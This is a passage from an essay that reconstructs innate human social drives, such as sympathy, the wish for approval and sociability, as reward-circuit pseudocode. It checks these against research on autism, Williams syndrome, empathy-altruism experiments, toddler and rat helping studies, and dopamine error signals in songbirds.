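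Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar replied in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019) that researchers had inferred a lack of social interest from behaviour that has other explanations. Their examples were avoiding eye contact, rarely pointing, making repetitive movements and echoing other people's words. Many autistic people report that they want friends, and some explain that eye contact is uncomfortable or makes it harder to listen. Jaswal and Akhtar also warned that parents and teachers who believe a child is uninterested may stop trying to engage with them.

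This is another case of different rewards producing the same behaviour. Suppose a child looks at a face when the reward for doing so, r, is greater than the discomfort, c. For most children, r might be 1 and c might be 0.3. A child with a weak social drive (r = 0.2, c = 0.3) will look away, and so will a child who likes people as much as most children do but finds their faces overwhelming (r = 1, c = 1.2). Byrnes's explanation of autistic social behaviour is closer to the second case, because it relies on unusually strong arousal.

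Making interactions less uncomfortable should help to distinguish discomfort from a difference in social reward. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a study in which infants who later received an autism diagnosis looked at faces less than other infants did. The difference was clearest when an adult was speaking or tickling, which is less predictable and perhaps more arousing than singing or playing with a toy. In another study, toddlers who later received a diagnosis looked at faces more when the interaction was more predictable. A simple lack of interest in people doesn't explain this well. But predictability might make an interaction more rewarding as well as less stressful, so the studies don't rule out a difference in reward.

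In *Attention to eyes is present but in decline* (2013), Warren Jones and Ami Klin tested when the difference begins. They repeatedly showed infants videos of a woman talking to the camera and tracked where the infants looked. At two months, those later diagnosed with autism looked at her eyes about as much as the others did. Their eye-looking then declined, and by age two they spent roughly half as much time looking at the eyes as typical children did.

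The main comparison included only 11 boys with autism, so it may not describe autistic children in general. *Behavioural markers for autism in infancy* stresses that the timing of symptoms varies greatly between individuals, and notes that researchers have found few obvious signs before 12 months. But *Sensory–movement underpinnings of lifelong neurodivergence* cites several other studies in which infants with a later diagnosis, or a positive screening result, at first looked at eyes at least as much as their peers. In those infants, looking at eyes more was associated with more difficulty recognising faces or using speech. This is some evidence against the idea that early eye contact builds later social skills.

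The finding weakens accounts in which autism begins with a missing innate cue. If an infant lacked a mechanism like Conspec, or found eyes unrewarding from birth, we would expect it to look at eyes less at two months. The finding doesn't completely rule out a fault in Conspec, because parents often put their faces in front of babies. A baby without the reflex might still see enough faces to look at eyes normally at two months.

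Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2021), in *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, describe two competing accounts of the impairment. It may be present from birth and disrupt later learning, or it may appear at around two to three months, as the cortex takes over from older brain regions. Jones and Klin's results support the second account.

These findings don't show what changes at that point. If newborns look at eyes by reflex and older infants look because they have learned that it is worthwhile, then a weak social reward would produce a gradual decline as learning took over, but so would a normal reward combined with strong discomfort. The decline is therefore consistent with a version of the social motivation theory in which the reflex is normal and the reward is weak, but it is equally good evidence for Jaswal and Akhtar's alternative.

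### Williams syndrome and friendly dogs

Autism and psychopathy are diagnosed from behaviour, so people with the same diagnosis may have different underlying conditions. Williams syndrome, by contrast, is caused by the loss of one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 that contains about 26 genes. It affects about one person in 7,500. People with the syndrome are typically very friendly, attentive to others and eager to approach strangers. Most also have difficulties in social understanding and an intellectual disability, as *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) describes.

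According to *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model*, most people with Williams syndrome have little social anxiety but marked anxiety about other things, so their sociability doesn't come from a general lack of fear. Many are socially isolated despite their strong wish for company. The syndrome therefore shows that fear of people can be separate from other fears, and that people can want company without being good at keeping it.

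Geneticists have partly worked out which of the genes missing in Williams syndrome affect sociability. *The sociability spectrum*, a review from 2020, reports that people with atypical deletions that spare the gene GTF2I are not unusually sociable, though they have some other features of the syndrome. The gene may also affect people without the syndrome. *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation* reports that some common variants of GTF2I in healthy people were associated with low social anxiety and more difficulty in conversation, a mild version of the combination seen in the syndrome.

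Experiments on mice support this. Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, found that mice with one copy of Gtf2i instead of two were more sociable. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) reports that mice lacking the whole region stayed unusually sociable after the activity of a neighbouring gene, Gtf2ird1, was restored.

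People with an extra copy of the whole region often have autism or social phobia, which suggests that the number of copies controls how sociable someone is. But Martin and colleagues found that mice with an extra copy of Gtf2i alone were no less sociable than normal. Other genes in the region may contribute, or mice may differ from people.

Dogs provide an independent comparison because they are much keener to approach people than wolves are, even wolves raised around humans. *The sociability spectrum* describes a comparison of dogs from 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves. One of the largest differences in their DNA was in a gene from the Williams syndrome region. A later study found signs that selection had acted on this part of the genome during domestication, and linked dogs' sociability to structural changes in GTF2I and the neighbouring GTF2IRD1. The same small region seems to affect sociability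 in people, mice and dogs, so it probably has something to do with social drives.

The deletion could change several parts of a functional specification, most obviously the strength of a reward for being with people. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* supports this, since people with the syndrome learned better when the feedback was social, as we would expect if it was especially rewarding. The deletion could also weaken the fear of strangers, which would lead people to approach strangers more often even if they wanted company no more than anyone else. The lack of social anxiety fits this explanation.

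The dog studies suggest that developmental timing might matter too. *The sociability spectrum* attributes dogs' friendliness to juvenile behaviour that persists into adulthood. If so, domestication might have left the social drive unchanged but delayed or removed the point at which young animals become wary.

Measuring how hard mice work to reach other mice could help to separate these possibilities. If mice with the deletion find company more rewarding, they should work harder than normal mice to reach a familiar companion. If they are only less afraid of strangers, they should work harder to reach an unfamiliar mouse but not a familiar one. Testing mice at different ages would show whether the difference is there from the start or appears when normal mice become more cautious.

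Even then, GTF2I would not correspond to one line of pseudocode. It encodes a protein that helps control the activity of other genes, so losing a copy can alter many processes as the brain develops. We can know the exact deletion without knowing which circuit it changes, or whether that circuit responds to faces, voices, smiles or the expectation of being liked.

Most of the triggers proposed in these theories came from other kinds of evidence. Blair based his distress cue on ethology, and the proposed innate face cue came from experiments on newborns and chicks. Psychiatric and genetic conditions are most useful for showing which motives and abilities can vary separately, and sometimes roughly how strong a motive is. Williams syndrome, for example, is good evidence against any specification in which wanting to approach people automatically brings the skill to understand them. To find out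 what makes a person with the syndrome approach a stranger, researchers would still have to vary the stranger's face, voice and behaviour one at a time, as Tinbergen did in his stickleback experiments.

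## A worked reconstruction: the drives behind sympathy and the wish for approval

Byrnes has proposed a single circuit that would make people care both how others feel and what others think of them. He arrived at it by combining everyday observation with his two-subsystem model, without measuring any neurons, so it is a good test of how far this kind of reasoning can go. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings, but he describes the drives he builds from these parts as speculative, and oversimplified at best.

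### Reading someone else's feelings

Suppose Zoe walks in looking miserable. Because of the symbol grounding problem, the innate circuits in your hypothalamus can't read her unhappiness directly from your cortex. Byrnes's solution has four steps.

First, crude detectors in the brainstem respond to a human face, gait, voice, touch or smell. Byrnes is confident that these detectors exist, because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. The detectors trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, which turns your attention to Zoe.

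Second, a short-term predictor learns what your cortex is representing whenever this reflex occurs. As with spiders, the predictor can then trigger the reflex by itself, so thinking about Zoe when she is in another town has some of the same effect as seeing her.

In the third step, the cortex learns concepts such as feeling stressed or feeling good from interoception, the sense of what is going on inside your own body. Another predictor learns which of these concepts go with actual pleasure, displeasure or arousal. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. Otherwise, it would also learn from moments when the idea and the feeling don't match. Someone reading about a furious man, for example, may think of rage while feeling fairly calm, and learning from such moments would gradually weaken the predictor's connection between the two.

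In the last step, the social attention reflex reduces your attention to your own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, your concepts of bodily feelings don't have to match what you feel, so they shift towards what fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. She is frowning, and you have learned from your own life that frowning goes with feeling bad. Your concept of feeling bad becomes weakly active, and the predictor signals displeasure. Because the reflex has just occurred, the innate circuit treats this signal as information about Zoe.

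The brain also has to distinguish Zoe's feelings from your feelings about her. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses the example of Zoe as a tyrannical boss. A predictor that takes in sights and sounds learns that her arrival is stressful for you, while the one that takes in bodily feelings responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed.

Only feelings can pass through this channel. You may realise that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but no innate circuit can recognise one. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't respond directly to what someone else sees or thinks.

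A simpler design would use innate detectors for smiles, frowns and cries, like the distress detector in Blair's theory. Byrnes doubts this is the main mechanism, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But that is an impression rather than a measurement, and blind people can still hear crying and laughter. A brain could easily use both designs.

### The circuit as pseudocode

In the format used for the other drives, the proposal looks like this:

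```
WHEN     innate detectors sense a person, or a learned
             predictor finds that one is in mind
THEN     turn attention to that person
         cut attention to own body for a fraction of a second
         other  = pleasure (+) or displeasure (−) reported by
                  the predictor trained on own feelings
         sign   = + for a friend, − for an enemy
         stakes = own jump in arousal on noticing the person
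         reward = sign × stakes × other
STRENGTH (against food, pain, curiosity: unknown)
FROM     (unknown; needs learned concepts of feelings)
```

Byrnes draws diagrams rather than writing an equation, so the multiplication is a simplification. If a friend seems moderately happy (0.5) and meeting them raises your arousal by 0.4, the reward is 0.2. The same happiness in a boss who raises your arousal by 1.2 gives a reward of 0.6. If the boss is an enemy, that reward becomes a punishment of 0.6, and the boss's misery would be rewarding. This is how Byrnes explains spite and schadenfreude (pleasure in other people's misfortunes).

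The line of pseudocode that sets the sign leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. Byrnes suggests that a person's sign moves towards "friend" if good things happen around them, for example if they bring food when you are hungry. He expects many other innate circuits to affect the sign but doesn't specify them, so a programmer with this pseudocode would still not know when a system should wish someone well.

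### One circuit, several drives

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to feel good | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

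The pseudocode contains nothing about who is thinking about whom, and Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to. The social attention reflex is strongest when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or calls out to you, and at those moments they are almost certainly thinking about you. If Zoe looks pleased just then, she is probably pleased with you. Reinforcement learning attaches value to whatever you were thinking just before a reward, so after thousands of such encounters you come to want Zoe to think well of you.

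Since the innate rule refers only to Zoe's feelings, it predicts that her happiness will be rewarding when she looks at you, even if you did nothing to earn it. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of bringing someone good news. He thinks the messenger enjoys the other person's happiness directly, and that any gain in prestige is incidental. A rival theory is that the messenger enjoys it because the other person will think more highly of them afterwards. Byrnes accepts that the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour.

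The second step, in which a predictor lets imagined people set off the circuit, makes pride possible. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him compliments a blog post, he gets a strong urge to read it again. He eventually realised he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

A reader pointed out a gap in Byrnes's account of social norms. People punish others even for harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Approval Reward could sustain this punishment once everyone expects punishers to be admired, but it couldn't start it. In reply, Byrnes added an earlier stage, in which people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse and onlookers learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values. This may be right, but the circuit explains norm enforcement only with additions like this.

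### Why people differ

Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person. If both come from one circuit, we might expect people high in one to be high in the other. His explanation is that different things set the circuit off in different people.

Suppose that glimpsing someone in the distance raises most people's arousal by 0.4, that eye contact raises it by 1, and that the circuit has no effect below 0.3. Phoebe's arousal is half as strong as usual, so a distant figure produces only 0.2 and eye contact 0.5. The circuit affects her only when people are looking at her, so she mainly learns to want their approval. Someone whose arousal is three times as strong as usual gets 1.2 from the distant figure and 3 from eye contact. If 3 is overwhelming, this person will avoid eye contact and get most of the circuit's rewards from people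 who are thinking about something else. They should end up with more sympathy relative to their wish for approval.

Byrnes thinks the second pattern is common in autism. He also suggests that very low arousal weakens all the circuit's rewards but leaves hunger intact, which would explain some cases of psychopathy. His account implies that extraverts and thrill-seekers should care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

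An autistic reader of *Social drives 2* reported the opposite pattern, with great sensitivity to other people's opinions and almost no concern for their feelings. Byrnes suggested that the concern might be present but unnoticed, or that it had once been so painful that the reader had learned not to trigger it. Either could be true, but if strong arousal can lead to more sympathy in one person and less in another, reports like this can't count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure each person's arousal to distant figures and to eye contact, and predict the balance of motives from that. They would also have to check whether the pattern holds, since many autistic people report wanting friends.

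### Whose approval matters

The line for stakes shows how everyday observation can correct a specification. Byrnes used to think that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we like or admire them. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high-stakes the interaction feels. He changed his mind when he thought of a boss whom he liked only mildly but whose approval would still affect him strongly. His nine-year-old son, who craves his parents' admiration, barely cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

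Liking and stakes usually go together, because people we admire have more power to hurt us. The example of the boss is useful because it separates the two, just as Tinbergen's dummies separated features that normally occur together. But a boss also controls your pay, so the wish to please one could be an ordinary learned value. The same could be true of a nine-year-old's wish to please his parents, since he depends on them in much the same way.

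*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* has an example without this problem. Byrnes would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do far more for his career. This suggests that practical benefits don't fully explain the wish for approval. It also means that "high-stakes" must refer to how aroused we feel, not to real consequences. The theory then risks becoming circular, because we might judge how intimidating people are by how much we want to impress them.

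Measuring arousal separately would avoid the circularity. An experimenter could record how much a volunteer's pupils widen when meeting each of several strangers, and later have each stranger give the volunteer the same compliment. Byrnes thinks tall people innately raise our arousal because they could beat us up. If he is right, praise from a tall stranger should please us more than the same praise from a short one, even if we like them equally.

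### Does empathy come for free?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that basic empathy needs no special circuit. The paper starts from a similar picture of the brain, in which the cortex learns concepts and another system learns to predict reward from them. Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for other people, would be wasteful, so "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" must share much of their representation. A system that has learned to treat its own pain as bad will therefore treat another person's pain as somewhat bad too. Evolution could then strengthen this response towards offspring and suppress it towards rivals. Millidge predicts that empathy should be widespread in mammals and stronger towards individuals more like oneself.

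In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes agrees that the concepts overlap but argues that learning would soon give them different values. Tofu and feta look alike, for example, but adults who like one don't keep liking the other because of the resemblance.

The learning rule given earlier for spiders shows how this would happen. Suppose a child gets a reward of 1 from eating chocolate, and has learned to predict it by adding 0.5 for "chocolate is being eaten" and 0.5 for "I am eating". When a friend eats chocolate, the child predicts 0.5 and gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, the error takes 0.1 off the value of "chocolate is being eaten" and 0.1 off the value of "my friend is eating", which started at 0. The child's next prediction is 0.3, and after five unrewarded predictions it is below 0.04.

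Byrnes's circuit prevents this in two ways. The predictor that reads feelings doesn't learn while it is reading someone else's, so it is never corrected for treating them as yours. The circuit also produces a real reward when a friend is happy, so a brain that expects one is correct.

When Byrnes raised the chocolate example in the comments on Millidge's post, Millidge replied that a lot of empathy does fade with experience. Where it lasts, Millidge suggested, the brain might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then provide actual reward or punishment, which is close to Byrnes's circuit. They still differ about how much evolution had to add, but both now expect some innate mechanism behind lasting concern.

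Ordinary learning can also create concern for a particular person. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, and proposes that people come to value someone's happiness if it predicts rewards for themselves. USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers work, reports that the effect continued after the rewards stopped. This is some evidence against the claim that such associations disappear quickly, although an online experiment can't show whether they would survive years without reward. Byrnes could also reply that the rewards had made the other person a friend, and that the innate circuit then kept the effect going.

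### Testing the readout

Byrnes and Millidge both think we understand other people's feelings partly by reusing what we learned from our own. People born unable to feel pain provide a test of this idea. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, showed such patients videos in which people got hurt but didn't visibly or audibly react. The patients rated the pain lower than other people did, and found the videos less unpleasant. But they were about as good as anyone else at recognising pain in faces.

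The first result suggests that personal experience contributes to the reaction, but the second shows that such experience isn't necessary for recognising pain. The patients had felt grief and disappointment, so a predictor trained on general displeasure could still have responded to an anguished face. An innate detector for such faces would also explain the second result.

Rats show a similar effect of experience. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011), Atsak, Orre and colleagues found that rats froze more while watching another rat receive shocks if they had previously been shocked themselves. A purely innate response to another rat's distress should not need this experience. But the rats might have learned to associate pain with the sounds they made when shocked.

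The brief loss of attention to one's own body has much less support, and two experiments seem to be evidence against it. In *Eye Contact Elicits Bodily Self-Awareness in Human Adults* (2014), Baltazar, Hazem and colleagues showed people a face that looked at them or away, and then an emotional picture. People's ratings of how strongly they had reacted matched their skin's electrical response better after a direct gaze. *Direct Gaze Enhances Interoceptive Accuracy* (Isomura and Watanabe, 2020) reported that people also counted their heartbeats more accurately when a face was looking at them.

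These tasks last for seconds, whereas Byrnes's effect lasts for a fraction of a second, so attention to the body could drop and recover during a task. A fairer test would check whether people are worse at noticing a sensation inside the body during the first half-second of eye contact. If they aren't, the circuit needs another way to distinguish a person's own feelings from someone else's.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

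Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people help others for the others' sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling sympathy or compassion for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The obvious alternative is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and we help to relieve our own discomfort.

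Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) separated these motives in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* by making it easy for some people to leave. In the experiment, 44 women students watched what appeared to be live video of "Elaine" receiving electric shocks. After two of the ten planned rounds, Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students had been told that they needed to watch only the first two rounds, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very like or very unlike the student's own. They expected similarity to increase empathy.

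| | Free to leave after two rounds | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the student | 18% took her place | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the student | 91% | 82% |

Relief at no longer seeing Elaine's pain can explain the top row but not the bottom row. In the top row, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching. With only 11 students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 18% and 91% is large.

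We would expect the bottom row from Sympathy Reward, because it depends on what you believe about someone, and walking out of the room doesn't make you believe that Elaine is fine. But you could also try not to think about her, and Byrnes accepts that Sympathy Reward encourages this. In *Social drives 1*, he says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. His answers include anxiety that keeps pulling their attention back, love, and the pleasure of seeing themselves as compassionate. The last is Approval Reward, so on his account a student's decision to help Elaine may involve both drives.

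Millidge's theory also fits the table, since it predicts more empathy for people like oneself. In Byrnes's circuit, similarity could increase empathy only by making Elaine more of a friend.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested mental escape directly in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* They told some participants that a memory procedure would soon make them forget about a person in need, and told others that it would help them remember. Those who felt empathy tended to help even if they expected to forget. This counts against the idea that they helped to avoid painful memories, but not against Sympathy Reward, because the thought of leaving someone to suffer is unpleasant while you are deciding, whatever you will remember later.

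The students might also have wanted to look good. In *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1986), Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to read notes from Janet, a lonely fellow student, then offered them a chance to spend time with her. Some believed that neither Janet nor the experimenter would find out if they refused. Even then, those the researchers had encouraged to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others. That rules out a reward that depends only on being seen to help. But a reward from imagining an observer, like that of the third helper described earlier, would produce the same result.

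### The dispute with Cialdini

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed another selfish motive. They argued that empathising with a victim makes people sad, and that people help because they have learned that helping cheers them up. *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?* (1987) reports two experiments designed to remove this motive. In the first, some participants received unexpected money or praise before they could help. In the second, some took a harmless pill that they believed would temporarily keep their mood from changing, even if they helped. The results of both suggested that empathy increased helping only when participants were sad and expected helping to cheer them up.

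If this is right, it is a problem for Sympathy Reward as well as for altruism. A payment doesn't help the victim, so it shouldn't replace the reward people get from believing that the victim is better off. But money and praise may also have distracted people from the victim, as may thinking about a strange pill.

Batson, Batson and colleagues (1989) replied in *Negative-State Relief and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*. They told some participants that a film they were about to watch would put them in a good mood whether or not they helped. People who felt little empathy helped less when they expected the film, but people who felt a lot of empathy helped just as much. This makes it unlikely that empathic people want only to feel better by any available means.

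Cialdini then changed his explanation. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) asked students to imagine a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble. Students were more willing to help people they were closer to, but empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for "oneness", a feeling that the other person is partly oneself. Batson's group soon published experiments in which empathy increased helping without this feeling of oneness.

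The dispute about oneness resembles the one between Byrnes and Millidge. If we help because our concepts of ourselves and others overlap, that supports Millidge's account. In Byrnes's circuit, the overlap helps us read someone's feelings, but the sign and the stakes determine whether we care. Questionnaires about closeness can't separate these factors, because a close friend scores high on all three.

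Batson and Cialdini mainly argued about ultimate goals, whereas a reward function specifies what triggers reward. Sympathy Reward is compatible with Batson's altruism, just as a parent's concern for a child can be altruistic even if reward created it.

Researchers often try to induce empathy by asking participants to imagine how a victim feels. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) combined many such experiments and found that asking this didn't reliably increase empathic concern compared with giving no instructions, but that telling people to stay objective reduced it. So people seem to react with concern unless they try not to, as we would expect if an involuntary reflex starts the process. But participants reported their own feelings and may have said what they thought was appropriate.

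### Toddlers who don't need the credit

Adults have had decades to learn that kindness brings praise, so infants are better evidence of an innate drive to help. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months, who saw an adult drop a clothes peg out of reach or fail to open a cupboard because the adult's hands were full. Twenty-two of them helped at least once, without praise or any other reward. In a later experiment, toddlers who had received a toy for helping were less likely to help afterwards, so toddlers don't seem to help in order to get toys.

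The infants might still have wanted the adult's gratitude. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. They measured the pupils of 36 two-year-olds who had watched an adult struggle to reach an object. One group could then help, a second saw another adult help, and parents held back the third group, so nobody helped. The children's pupils narrowed by similar amounts whether the child or the other adult had helped, and stayed wider when nobody did.

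If the toddlers had wanted only credit for helping, watching someone else help should not have calmed them. That it did is some of the best evidence that Sympathy Reward, or something like it, can operate without Approval Reward. But the toddlers may have cared about the adult's task rather than the adult. A child who likes things to be finished would relax once the object was back in place, regardless of how the adult felt. Experimenters could separate these explanations by having the adult lose interest in the object before anyone returns it.

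Pupil dilation shows arousal but not whether it is pleasant. In *Evidence for a Developmental Shift in the Motivation Underlying Helping in Early Childhood* (2023), Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues used a depth camera to measure how upright children stood, since people tend to stand taller when they feel good. Two-year-olds' posture was similar after helping and after watching someone else help. Five-year-olds stood taller after helping than after watching, and in a second experiment they stood taller still if they had an audience.

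The five-year-olds fit Byrnes's view that Sympathy Reward brings only relief when suffering ends, and that people who feel better than before are enjoying approval. The two-year-olds are harder to explain, because they have already met thousands of friendly gazes and, on his account, should have learned from them to want approval.

He could reply that they do want it but don't yet see helping as a way to get it. Botto and Rochat's *Sensitivity to the Evaluation of Others Emerges by 24 Months* (2018) supports this. By their second birthday, children in this study adjusted how they played with a toy depending on whether an adult was watching and had seemed pleased or displeased earlier. Two separate circuits that mature at different ages would also fit all these results.

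### Rats that free and feed companions

If the circuit is old, other mammals should have some form of it. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) trapped one rat from each pair of cagemates in a tube whose door only the other could open. In daily one-hour sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or contained a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, rats opened both tubes and often left some chips for the companion they had freed.

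The controls rule out simple interest in the door, but not a wish for company, which would produce the same behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat came out into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening the door. Silberberg and colleagues objected in *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats* (2014) that these rats had already learned to associate the door with company. Cox and Reichel answered this in *Rats Display Empathic Behavior Independent of the Opportunity for Social Interaction* (2020). Their rats learned to pull a chain that released another rat from a pool of water, even though the released rat escaped to a place they couldn't reach.

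That leaves relief from the other rat's distress. Byrnes concedes that rats might have something much simpler than his circuit, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat. The helper would then need no concept of the other rat's feelings. Playing recorded squeaks while the companion stayed trapped would show whether the sound alone was enough to reward the helper.

The distinction between friend and enemy has better support. *Pro-Social Behavior in Rats Is Modulated by Social Experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) reports that white rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but not those of a black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, they freed strangers of that strain too. White rats that had grown up only with black-and-white rats did not free white strangers.

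A reward for ending any rat's distress can't explain this pattern. The pattern also counts against the simplest form of Millidge's prediction, because the last group didn't help the rats that most resembled them. But a rat may not know what it looks like, so the similarity its brain registers could depend on which rats it grew up with. None of these rats showed that they wanted a stranger to suffer. Byrnes says he couldn't readily find evidence either way on whether rats will work to harm a rival, so the minus sign in the pseudocode has no support from rat studies.

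*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) provides some evidence about arousal. Rats given midazolam, which reduces anxiety, mostly failed to free a trapped companion but still opened a tube for chocolate. We would expect this if arousal scales social rewards but not food rewards, but also if rats help in order to reduce their own anxiety.

Rats also feed each other. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients*, Márquez, Rennie and colleagues (2015) let rats choose between two arms of a maze. Both arms gave the chooser the same food, but only one also fed a partner rat. Choosers came to prefer the arm that fed both rats, provided the partner visibly tried to reach the food. They gained no extra food by doing so, so hunger can't explain the preference. The need for a visible cue suggests that choosers were responding to what their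 partners did, but it remains unclear whether they represented the partner as hungry or just reacted to its movements.

### What each line rests on

| Part of the pseudocode | Basis | Main evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors sense a person | Behaviour | Newborns follow face-like patterns; nearly all animals treat their own species differently |
| A person in mind is enough | Behaviour | People help when they could leave and expect to forget; compliments please us when we remember them |
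| Attention to one's own body drops | Brain architecture | The circuit needs a way to tell whose feelings it is reading; the gaze experiments seem to point the other way |
| A predictor trained on own feelings reads the other's | Mostly brain architecture | The cortex learns from scratch; people who can't feel pain and rats with experience of shocks offer some behavioural support |
| Friends' feelings count more than strangers' | Behaviour | Rats free strangers of strains they have lived with |
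| The sign reverses for enemies | Behaviour | Everyday experience of spite; no support from the rat experiments |
| Arousal scales the reward | Behaviour, weakly | Byrnes's example of the boss; rats given midazolam |
| What makes someone a friend | Neither | Byrnes leaves most of it to other circuits |
| One rule produces both sympathy and the wish for approval | Neither | Byrnes finds it elegant, but says there could equally have been two, three or seven circuits |
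| Strength against other drives | Neither | Unknown |
| Age at which it starts | Neither | Toddlers' behaviour sets a rough upper limit, if their helping comes from this circuit |

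## How drives inferred from behaviour fared when circuits were measured

Nobody has yet found the neurons that would run Byrnes's circuit, so we can't check his pseudocode against them. But biologists developed similar theories of how birds learn to sing, why animals eat and why isolated animals seek company long before anyone could record the cells involved, and researchers have since tested all three with neural data. We can see from these cases which parts of each theory held up and which had to change, but not how often such theories are right, because researchers are more likely to look for a circuit when the theory already works well.

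### Birdsong

A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song before it can sing. The memory could then control the bird's singing muscles directly, or the bird could listen to itself and adjust its voice until the sound matched the memory. Masakazu Konishi, then a graduate student at Berkeley, realised that deafness would distinguish between these possibilities, because only direct control would still work without hearing.

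In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Konishi describes deafening the birds by removing their inner ears. Sparrows that had heard an adult's song but were deafened before they could sing developed abnormal songs, while adult sparrows that had already learned their songs kept singing them normally. In 1965 Konishi published his conclusion that young songbirds compare their own voices with a stored "template". Deaf roosters crowed much like hearing ones, and Konishi remarks that a study of chickens alone might have suggested that birds don't need to hear themselves.

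The deafening experiments showed what information the bird must use, but not where the template is, how the brain scores a match or what it does with the score. *Auditory feedback in learning and maintenance of vocal behaviour*, a 2000 review, still listed how birds evaluate song as unknown. It also reported that in some species, an adult's song slowly deteriorates after deafening, but destroying a forebrain region called LMAN prevents this. The deterioration therefore seems to come from a circuit that actively changes the song, rather than from passive drift. *The Role of Auditory Feedback in Birdsong* (Konishi, 2004) reported that nobody had found neurons that responded to disturbed feedback in the area where researchers expected them.

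In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues identified midbrain neurons that respond to errors in song. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 adult zebra finches, in a region that sends dopamine to Area X, which birds need to learn songs. To simulate errors, the researchers played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one syllable a little under half the times a bird sang it. Seventeen neurons responded to these errors, including 13 of the 14 that the researchers confirmed were connected to Area X. On average, the 17 neurons' firing fell by 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable was undistorted.

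The template theory doesn't predict the rise. If the neurons signalled only how well the song matched the template, a clean syllable would produce the same signal however often earlier ones had gone wrong. Gadagkar and colleagues tested this in ten birds by distorting one syllable about 50% of the time and another about 20%. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, the average scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so a clean syllable beats the average by 0.5 and 0.2. The measured rises were 67% and 22%, which is close to the same ratio. The falls should have been larger for the syllable that usually came out clean, but they were 59% and 63%, which is not a reliable difference. Dopamine neurons in mammals also adjust their firing only weakly to how far an outcome falls short of expectation.

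In the format used for other drives, the result looks like this:

```
WHEN     singing
THEN     match  = how close the sound is to the remembered song
         signal = match − recent average match for this syllable
         make movements that came before a positive signal
             more likely
```

Konishi had inferred that the birds match their songs to a template, and the recordings identified the signal involved. As Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains, the birds compare their songs both with the template and with a prediction based on recent practice. Deafening could not have separated these comparisons, because a deaf bird can't make either.

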